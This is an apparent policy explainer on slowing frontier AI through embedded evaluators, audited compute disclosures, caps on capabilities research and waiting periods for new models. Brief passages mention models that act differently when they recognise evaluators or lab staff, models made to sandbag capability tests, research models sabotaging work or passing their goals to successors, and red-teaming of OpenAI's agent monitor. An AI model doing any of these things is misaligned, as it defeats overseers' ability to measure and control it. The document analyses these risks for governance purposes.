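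METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier pilot covering AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported by contrast that no company had removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions the evaluators marked. The two studies asked different questions, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, closer access probably leads to more redaction, since evaluators who see more of a company's research rely on more of its secrets.

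Even so, METR's access revealed something the public would otherwise have missed. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of that report Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

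METR has also disagreed with its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. These reviews are evidence against the worry that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill will only flatter it, although Anthropic did not have to change anything in response.

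### Who appoints the evaluators and who pays them

That lack of power is the main weakness in Amodei's comparison with banking. A bank supervisor works for the state, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic chose METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw.

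METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Embedding evaluators in the companies makes the problem worse, since people who share an office and go to the same Friday drinks become friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Daily contact with staff keeps embedded evaluators well informed but also puts their independence at risk, so it would help to rotate them and to have a second team that never works on site check their conclusions.

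Financial dependence on developers is less of a problem at METR. It gets most of its income from donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies. METR's *Updates* reported in August that the organisation had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could survive a quarrel with any one developer, although it could still lose its access.

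The Accenture arrangement is harder to defend. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture makes its money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. An evaluator with that much business at stake has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. In November, Amodei proposed that federal legislation include embedded evaluators. Such a law could let someone other than the company appoint them.

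An embedded team can also fail if the company steers the team towards its better-run projects, or if the AI being tested behaves differently for evaluators. In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with AI lab staff. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows when they have recognised someone.

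Outsiders could notice some of these failures. Warning signs include a team publishing only favourable findings, redactions increasing when the evaluators are not allowed to list them, and a journalist or victim revealing a serious incident even though the evaluators had been on site throughout.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile that freedom can be. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking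 out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way he communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right, and both sides could be partly right, since a researcher may have permission to talk to an evaluator and still pass on something the company meant to keep confidential. The dispute did not stop METR from publishing criticism of OpenAI. On October 22 it released the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

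Whatever happened, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators. A company could reassure them by agreeing in writing beforehand what staff may tell an evaluator, and by promising not to punish anyone who stays within those terms. Evaluators with their own right to see documents would also depend less on one employee's judgment about what to share.

### How a compute disclosure would work

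A share of compute is a number, so it is easier to turn into a legal limit than the judgments that interviews and reviews produce. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips needs a verified record of how companies use compute, because the simplest way to break any rule is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Even a rule that new models must wait before helping with research would need auditors to confirm that no internal job was running one during the wait.

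*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed design. Dean and Larsen published it quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they write that they are not very confident in any single detail.

The company begins by logging everything that runs on its chips, measured in GPU-hours (one specialised AI chip working for one hour). For a research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. It also records which AI agent started the job and which other jobs it started in turn, so that an auditor can trace a chain of automated experiments back to its start. For customers' use of a model, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text processed, and whether any of that text later goes into training.

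The company then classifies the work. Chips differ in power, so it first converts their hours into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours of Nvidia's H100 chip. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle. Dean and Larsen's example company ends up with these accounts:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
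| Serving customers, with no later use in training | 19% |
| Serving customers, with later use in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2 percent also counts towards capabilities, because the company trains on the results, so the capabilities total is 66 percent. That leaves 4 percent for research that mainly serves other purposes, such as safety.

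The company would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its conversion rates between chips, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects drawn at random, in proportion to the compute they use, from the category of research that does not improve capabilities.

Even a sample of this size makes large-scale mislabelling hard to hide. If a tenth of the compute in that category really goes to capabilities research, the chance that all 30 draws miss it is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 percent. If the mislabelled part is only a fiftieth, the sample misses it more than half the time, but then the company has gained very little. If the example company moved 10 points of capabilities research into the category, that research would make up 10 of the 14 points there, and most of the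 30 descriptions would have to be false or misleading to hide this.

Dean and Larsen would start by putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to a document that carries real liability, such as a company's financial statements. They expect executives who could face penalties for a false figure to do a good deal of their own checking. Liability would be less effective against a conspiracy that the company's leaders didn't know about.

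Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the figures. According to Lifland, the auditor must check both that the compute it can see went where the company claims and that the company has no other compute. A company can defeat the first check with false labels or doctored logs, and the second with chips that never appear in the logs. Comparing the logs with chip purchases, rental contracts and electricity use would help with both. A scientific brief for the United Nations (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that are technically possible for outsiders to verify today or in the near future.

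### The hard cases

Dean and Larsen count research that serves both safety and capability entirely as capabilities research. They think the exact border matters little as long as a company cannot use exempt compute to make large gains in capability.

The strict rule closes a loophole, but it can also discourage safety work. A safety team that found a way to make a model more honest, and incidentally more useful, would be using up the company's allowance for capabilities research. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call for accounting standards that are hard to game and don't discourage responsible work on risks. Here those aims conflict. The strict rule seems better for a limit meant to slow a race, because a looser one would give every team a reason to describe its work as safety research. A regulator could soften the strict rule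 with a small, separately audited allowance for mixed projects.

Compute outside the company is harder to track. A developer could have a contractor run experiments on the contractor's own chips, or use a rival's model to do its research. Lifland also worries that an outsider could use the developer's publicly available models to do research, then pass the results back to the developer. The example company's accounts would list that compute under serving customers.

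Dean and Larsen are especially worried about outside compute and mislabelling because a company can drift into either without anyone plainly lying. For example, a manager under pressure to meet a target might buy a dataset instead of generating it, or describe a borderline project generously. They recommend that each disclosure explicitly state that the company does not use outside compute or mislabel projects, so that drifting into either would make the statement false.

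### What an error of 6 percent means

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A binding limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat, and their proposal lists seven kinds of attack on the accounts. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even if a company made a significant effort to cheat. The error could be smaller for an honest company. The 6 percent figure comes from reasoning about possible attacks and has not been tested at a real developer.

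It also assumes a much more intrusive audit than the four basic steps. An auditor who only reads the company's database cannot tell whether it accurately records what the chips did or omits some chips. The extra measures have to check both using evidence the company does not control, and also detect false labels.

Whether a 6 percent error is acceptable depends on what it is a percentage of and how tight the limit is. Dean and Larsen use a 15 percent cap on capabilities research when they estimate the effect of their plan. Under that cap, if the error is six points of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. If the error is 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share is still below 16 percent. A regulator would have to specify which it meant before setting the cap. In the example company, where capabilities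 research takes 64 percent, either error would be tolerable.

A false disclosure might show up in the company's products. If the reported share of capabilities research fell by two-thirds but the models kept improving as fast as before, the auditor would have good reason to look for missing compute. That would not prove cheating, since better algorithms can get more out of the same chips. But embedded evaluators could investigate, which is a reason to use the two tools together.

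### Trade secrets and customer privacy

Companies' strongest objection to both tools is that outsiders would learn too much. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

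Anyone who wants to slow the race has to take that reason for redaction seriously, because a published account of how one company doubled its speed could help the others do the same. But almost any detailed evidence about a company's rate of progress would help its rivals, so the same reason can justify removing nearly everything that would let outsiders check the evaluators' conclusions.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for publishing much more. Cotra says companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence. Publishing that evidence would let other companies copy what works, and let outside scientists, who stand to gain much less than company employees from faster AI development, join the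 argument. Readers could also tell which evaluators are good, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

A sensible compromise is to let evaluators see everything and require the company to justify each redaction to an outside party. METR's right to list what Anthropic removed partly achieves this, but Anthropic still decides what to remove.

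A compute disclosure faces the same objection, since it would publish some of the information that Anthropic calls sensitive. Percentages would reveal less than totals, but they would still show rivals how hard a company was working on its next model, and a sudden shift of compute from research to customers might reveal that a training run had ended. Lifland considers publishing the figures desirable but not strictly necessary. An auditor could see the full accounts and announce only whether the company had kept to its limit. That would protect more secrets, but rivals and the public would have to trust the auditor.

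Customers also have a claim to secrecy. Some have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of what they type, and Dean and Larsen would leave those conversations out of the logs. The auditor would still see the account, the model and the amount of text, which would confirm that somebody used the service but may not show that the customer was genuine. A contractor doing secret research for the developer would therefore have a reason to ask for such a contract. If the auditor could not verify a large account, it could count the account's usage as capabilities research, but this would penalise developers whose customers, such as hospitals or banks, have good reasons for privacy.

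Evaluators also have to keep the secrets they learn. In February, METR (2026) described a system of six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In August, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and had probed its systems in May, when they tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An auditor that held every frontier developer's workload logs would be a far more attractive target.

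## Limiting the compute spent on making models more capable

Once outsiders can check how a developer divides its compute, a regulator can limit the part that goes to capabilities research. Leicht notes that limits on resources are popular because they are "easy to measure and easy to agree to". A regulator can count chips but not good ideas, and the United Nations brief on verification points out that only a few companies have large numbers of chips. Chips are also too expensive for a developer to replace without being noticed. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion.

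A limit on compute slows progress because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. With fewer chips, they run fewer experiments, train smaller models and have fewer AI agents to help them. Lifland would restrict all of this work, not only large training runs. If experiments continue while large training runs are paused, unused improvements pile up. Rivals can steal them in the meantime, and they can cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes.

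### Four ways to divide the chips

| Design | Most that it leaves for capabilities research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 15% on capabilities research | 15% | Somebody must decide which research counts |
| Minimum of 70% for serving customers | 30% | The company needs enough real customers |
| Minimum of 25% for published safety research | 75% | The company can take the compute from customers |
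| Full temporary stop | 0% | Safety research may stop too |

Dean and Larsen prefer the compute cap. In their example, a company cuts the total share of its compute that goes to capabilities from 66 percent to 20 percent. The share for serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent, and the shares for classifiers that detect misuse and for research with little effect on capabilities each rise from 4 percent to 11 percent.

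In August, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research. Auditors would check that a company had published the results and code from its safety research, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. They would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company that counted capabilities research as safety research would fund it alone and share the benefit with its competitors.

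If publishing safety research would expose the company's best models and code, researchers may avoid testing their ideas on them. The group would therefore start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, adjust the publication rules until they worked, and only then raise the minimum to 25 percent. Even so, it assumes the published work would help capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them directly.

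A 25 percent safety minimum might not slow anything on its own. The example company could keep its 66 percent for capabilities and find the extra compute by serving fewer customers. That could still be worthwhile. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modeled a lab that divides its chips among capabilities, safety and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety early on cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. The best rule Gan tested, which also cut capabilities research, lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. These figures depend on how many lost services the regulator will tolerate and on how quickly safety research turns compute into useful knowledge, which nobody has measured well.

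A full pause is the easiest option to order at short notice, and the AI Futures Project suggests it as a stopgap until better rules are ready. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause doesn't gain the most time at the capability levels where time matters most. It recommends adjusting limits on research compute as AI advances and taxing the deployment of more capable models.

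### Why a fourfold cut does not slow progress fourfold

Suppose Dean and Larsen's example company has to cut the share of its compute spent on capabilities research from 64 percent to 15 percent. If its total compute stays the same, the compute for that research falls by a factor of 4.3. But the company keeps its staff, its existing models and everything it has learned, and its researchers will drop their least promising experiments first.

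Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that makes it possible to put a number on this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour stays the same and compute falls to 15/64 of its old level (about 23%), software would improve at (15/64)^0.45, or 0.52, times its old speed.

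A cap may also reduce research labour, because AI agents do a growing share of the research and the chips they run on count towards the cap. If agents did all the work and the cap cut their labour in proportion, the two exponents would add up to 1 and progress would slow by the full factor of 4.3. A cap should therefore slow progress more as AI takes over more of the research.

The AI Futures Project's own estimate lies between these two results. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion (a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI doing AI research) go about five times as fast. By the same rule, cutting compute by a factor of 4.3 would slow it by a factor of about 2.8.

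METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli's post also argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would give them more compute, and that accounting for this puts AI's share below half. If that is right, more of the acceleration came from compute, which a regulator can restrict directly.

### The estimate of a one-year delay

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Their group makes its projections with the AI Futures Model, in which capability depends on training compute and software efficiency. Software improves through research, which needs labour and compute for experiments, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better models add to the research labour, which helps improve later models.

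The estimate assumes that the cap starts on time and that companies obey it. It also depends on how strongly compute affects research and how close the explosion is. If progress slows by a factor of 2.8, work that would have taken seven months takes about nineteen, a delay of a year. If it slows by a factor of only 1.9, as in the formula with constant labour, the delay is about six months.

A cap also gains less time if the explosion is nearer. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that one member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by May 2027. On that timeline, a cap that began in January 2027 would have only four or five months of progress to slow, and slowing it by a factor of 2.8 would add about eight months. The one-year estimate is best read as the middle of a wide range, roughly several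 months to two years, and not as a forecast that a law could rely on.

Dean and Larsen themselves think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. The AI Futures Project expects a cap set at a constant percentage to gain most of its time while models are still relatively weak, but time is worth more later, when the risks are greater and the models can help with safety research. This is one reason to combine a cap with a waiting period for new models, as elifland and romeo (2026) recommend in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*.

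A regulator could also set a cap that takes effect only once a company passes a threshold. IFP, a think tank that works on innovation policy, proposes first specifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company passed that level, policy would push it to shift compute and staff towards customers, new applications or safety. This avoids slowing companies down before it is needed, but somebody has to notice in time that a company has passed the threshold, and the company would have a reason to dispute it.

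### How caps go wrong

A company can obey a cap on compute and still speed up by finding algorithms that need less of it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimated how much compute each had taken to develop, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such work much. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled each year, so caps may become more effective, but companies could still develop innovations that need little compute.

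As with hidden compute, the regulator would see models improving as fast as before even though the audited share of research had fallen. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure the capabilities of unreleased models and tighten the limits if those capabilities rise too fast. Companies might then make their models do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could usually detect this, for example by briefly training a model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

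Research can also move to places the cap does not cover. California's SB 27, a bill that would cap research compute, exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies would do their research with smaller models, or leave it to startups whose work would not count towards the cap. Warning signs would include a cluster of new models just below the threshold, and startups that use enormous amounts of a developer's AI and then sell it data or training methods. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for small models. The obvious remedy for outside research is to count it towards the cap of whichever developer uses the results, though investigators would have to trace where an idea came from.

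The easiest way to evade a cap is to relabel capabilities research as safety research or product development. If either category doubles in the month a cap takes effect, while the same people are still working on the same code, the auditor should ask why. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than leave harmful work uncapped. If the distinction proved too hard to enforce, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety research and product development.

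If companies choose how to measure the share of compute they spend on research, they can report a lower share without doing less research. Lifland and colleagues point out that a developer with many kinds of chips could pick the method, and assign its chips, in ways that make its research share look small. The regulator could remove most of this freedom by setting a single conversion rate for each chip.

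Finally, the compute allowed under a fixed percentage cap grows with the company's total. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2 times a year. If the example company begins with 100 units of compute and grows at that rate, a 15 percent cap allows it 15 units for capabilities research at first, 33 after a year and 73 after two. In about 22 months it passes the 64 units it used before the cap. It would still have less than a quarter of the research compute it would have had without the cap, but that compute would keep growing 2.2 times a year.

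This matters a good deal if the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is right. The model measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and if compute grows half as fast, that length also grows half as fast. A fixed share would then delay progress once, without making it permanently slower.

Regulators would notice the problem if a company reported a steady percentage while its chip purchases and electricity use kept rising. They could set the cap in chip-hours instead, or lower the percentage every year. To hold the example company at 15 units, the percentage would have to fall to about 7 percent after one year and 3 percent after two.

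Growth also makes lifting a cap riskier, because the company can immediately move its chips back to research. Forethought examined a much longer plan, in which countries pause software progress around 2030 but keep building data centres. By 2033 they would have 100 times as much compute, and if the deal then collapsed, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. A one-year cap would create a much smaller danger of this kind, and a regulator could reduce it by raising the limit in steps.

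### The gaming objection

Leicht's main complaint about input limits is that they "seem fairly easy to game". Dean and Larsen reply that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. At worst, the example company would then use 21 percent of its compute for capabilities research instead of 15. The cap would be weaker but still useful. By the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, it would slow the company's progress by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.8, and the delay in the seven-month example would shrink from twelve months to about eight.

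This reply addresses cheating but not legal ways to adapt. Audits can't stop a company from inventing better algorithms or buying more chips. Leicht's objection is therefore weaker against a strict one-year cap than against one that stays unchanged for five years.

Other limits have similar problems. Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z and so scored badly on ordinary text. They still consider a concrete number harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe. A percentage that applies to every company also gives officials less room to favour one or punish another.

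### Who gains and who loses

Customers would probably benefit at first, because companies would have far more computing power to sell them and might have to lower prices to find enough buyers. Later, customers would be worse off because better models would arrive later than they otherwise would have. Gan's model includes the same tradeoff, in which delaying a frontier model harms customers more if the finished model would improve services more.

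How a customer minimum affects a developer depends on whether it can sell the extra capacity. Downing reports that Anthropic spent under $3 billion on serving customers in six months, less than a third of its compute bill. A 70 percent minimum on a bill of that size would require about $6.2 billion. Anthropic's revenue from Claude already covers the cost of serving it, so the company could earn more in the short run if demand kept up. Its longer-term plans would suffer, because it has signed contracts for about $800 billion worth of chips and could use far fewer of them to build the models whose revenue is supposed to cover those contracts. A research lab with no product would find the minimum almost impossible to meet.

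Capping the share of compute that companies spend on research would do the least harm to those that are better at selling AI than at inventing it. Leicht credits Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with generating excitement about the idea by suggesting that Meta might move compute from research to customers, but adds that cynics could see this as an attempt to present Meta's weakness in research as a virtue. Such a cap also protects the largest companies' advantage, because a company with five times a rival's compute could still use five times as much for research.

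Chipmakers might even benefit, because under a cap of 15 percent of compute, a developer that wants one more chip for capabilities research has to buy nearly seven and find other uses for the rest.

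## Making developers wait before new models help build the next ones

A compute cap limits how many chips a developer can use for capabilities research. A waiting period instead limits the quality of the AI models that help with that research. For a set time after training a new model, the developer may not use it to help build the next one, so its researchers have to use older models.

The waiting period is meant to slow a feedback loop. A better model helps researchers write code, choose experiments and analyse results faster, so they finish the next model sooner. That model helps them even more, so its successor takes even less time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei, who compares the waiting period to the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, calling it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation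 loop".

AI models already seem to be helping build their successors. Anthropic has said that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

### When the clock starts and what stays legal

One of the five principles Amodei proposed for federal law in November is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. It would bar companies from using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is meanwhile trying a 14-day version itself, for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). During the 14 days, it can still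 use the model for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

Neither version is exact enough to enforce. According to Lifland and colleagues, California's SB 27 comes closer. The waiting period starts from the developer's last change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During the wait, the developer may keep training the model, evaluate it, sell it to customers, and run it for safety and security. It may not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The bill does not yet set the length of the wait.

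Because the waiting period restarts whenever the model is changed, a company can't wait it out with a rough version and then upgrade it. But a small repair would also restart the period, which gives the company a reason to delay fixing a fault in a model its researchers already use.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version. The developer regularly saves copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and sends an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. For a set period afterward, the developer may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or large groups of agents. In an emergency, the auditor could end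 the wait early for one named checkpoint, such as a patched model needed to counter a harmful one.

A company could get around a rule that covers only significant improvements by making many small ones. This version also addresses that problem. Under annawang's rule, the developer compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements add up until they trigger a new wait. The developer could train the next checkpoint in the meantime. If training had to pause, developers would have a reason to produce fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would pile up unused.

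### Fourteen days, ninety days or nine months

In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait than either of Amodei's. Its best guess was that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, gives a sense of what these lengths mean. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the top score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the models available for research would trail the newest one by these amounts:

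| Proposal | Wait | Gap in index points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary trial | 14 days | 0.5 |
| Amodei's proposal for law | 60 to 90 days | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| AI Futures Project | 9 months | 10.5 |

If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the gaps would double too, so a wait of fixed length holds research back more when AI is improving faster. But the index doesn't measure how much a point helps a researcher, and researchers could easily miss a half-point difference.

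### How much time a wait gains

A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model and lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. Häggström, a mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, assumes in Anthropic's favour that no progress happens during the waits, and still finds that they would achieve little. If six more generations of models lead to one that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days.

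An example with invented numbers shows how this adds up. Suppose the next generation of models takes eight months to build, every generation needs the same amount of work, and each new generation doubles the speed of research once researchers are allowed to use it. The table shows the month each generation is finished.

| Generation | No wait | Half-month wait | Two-month wait | Nine-month wait |
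|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 12.25 | 13 | 16 |
| 3 | 14 | 14.5 | 16 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 15.75 | 18 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 19 | 26.75 |

During a wait, the company works at half the speed it otherwise could, so a two-month wait at first delays it by one month per generation. None of the waits delays the first generation. The half-month wait delays the fifth generation by a total of one month, the two-month wait by three and a half months, and the nine-month wait by more than eleven.

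The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress is far more detailed, but it gives similar results for the two shorter waits. Lifland used it to project how much later AI would reach two milestones: matching the best human researchers, and so fully automating AI research, and being able to automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock ran the model separately to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

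| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays grow from left to right because later milestones come after more rounds of the loop. Both analyses use the same underlying model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the projected delays to the first two milestones are medians of wide distributions, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer.

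The 60-to-90-day projection generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. If researchers could use minor upgrades immediately, their tools would trail the frontier by less and the delay would shrink. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of accelerating progress, but Anthropic has called its wait an experiment and could end it.

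A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the current pacing proposals would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei argued for in September. Lifland calls 60 to 90 days a good first step but recommends a longer period. Even the 14-day trial lets Anthropic practice separating what a new model may do from what it may not. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), saw the gap between the 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies, and reported that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

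### How waiting periods compare with compute caps

A waiting period slows research only as much as the newest model would have sped it up, whereas a compute cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, whether people or AI are doing the work. The slowdown from a waiting period is modest while people still do much of the research. It grows once AI does nearly all of it, because the pace then depends largely on the quality of the available models.

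In the invented example, a cap that halved the speed of research throughout would delay the first generation by eight months and the fifth by fifteen and a half, so more than half of the delay would come before the first new generation arrived. The generations would also keep speeding up, with the fifth arriving one month after the fourth. With a nine-month wait and no cap, that gap would be two and a quarter months. The wait gains less time in total than the cap, but more of it comes late, when time is most valuable.

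That is the main reason to combine caps and waits. In August the AI Futures Project recommended choosing either its nine-month rule or minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. In November elifland and romeo recommended the combination, setting aside political feasibility. They rated caps alone as about as good as waits or slightly better, thought they might well change their minds, and would push for whichever had better political prospects. They were responding to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who favours blocking internal deployment over moving compute away from research. SB 27 contains both a cap and a wait.

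It is less clear which is easier to check. A wait looks simpler because an auditor can confirm a date without converting different chips into a common unit or deciding what share of a company's work is capabilities research. But it still needs verified compute accounts, as Lifland argues nearly all pacing rules do. Dean and Larsen propose a log that records, for each internal use of a model, the model's name and a pointer to any research jobs it launched. An auditor could search the log for models still in their waiting period.

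A small violation could also matter more under a wait than under a cap. A company that hides a little compute from a cap gets a little more research done, but one that secretly runs its newest model on the same few chips might get ideas or code that improve every experiment on all its other chips. The 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen consider achievable is therefore less reassuring for a wait. Under annawang's version, the auditor would at least have less to interpret, since any internal use other than safety testing would be a violation.

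### Freezing the level instead of the date

A capability freeze, as elifland and romeo define it, uses a fixed capability level instead of a date. A regulator picks the level, and developers may not use any model above it for AI research, however old the model is.

Under a waiting period, the capability level allowed for research rises automatically as models complete their wait. If a company trains a model far better than any before it, a nine-month rule lets that model into research nine months later, even if nobody understands it yet. Under a freeze, somebody has to decide to let it in. The AI Futures Project described its nine-month rule as one way to cap the level allowed for research, and thought the cap might rise over time.

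Either rule has a benefit besides the delay. A model that helps with research could sabotage it, or train its successor to share its own goals instead of the ones its developers intended. The AI Futures Project argues that if developers keep their newest models out of research, it will be longer before the models doing the research can do either of these things.

The drawback of a freeze is that the gap between the best models and those allowed for research keeps growing. If the best models kept improving by 14 index points a year, the allowed models would be 14 points behind after one year and 28 after two. Each month would increase the reward for cheating and the size of the jump when the freeze ended. A freeze also depends on measuring capability well, whereas a plain waiting period needs only a date. A freeze therefore seems better suited to a specific danger, such as a model that could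 run the whole research cycle alone, than to routine use.

### How a wait can fail

SB 27's exemption for small models undermines its waiting period as well as its cap, because a model's age is a poor guide to its capability when algorithms are improving quickly. Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained model below the limit can probably already beat the larger models that companies could use after a wait of several months. A company could train a small model, use it for research immediately, and obey the law while using better tools than the wait was supposed to permit. Lifland and colleagues fear that the wait would then do little to slow the period of fastest progress.

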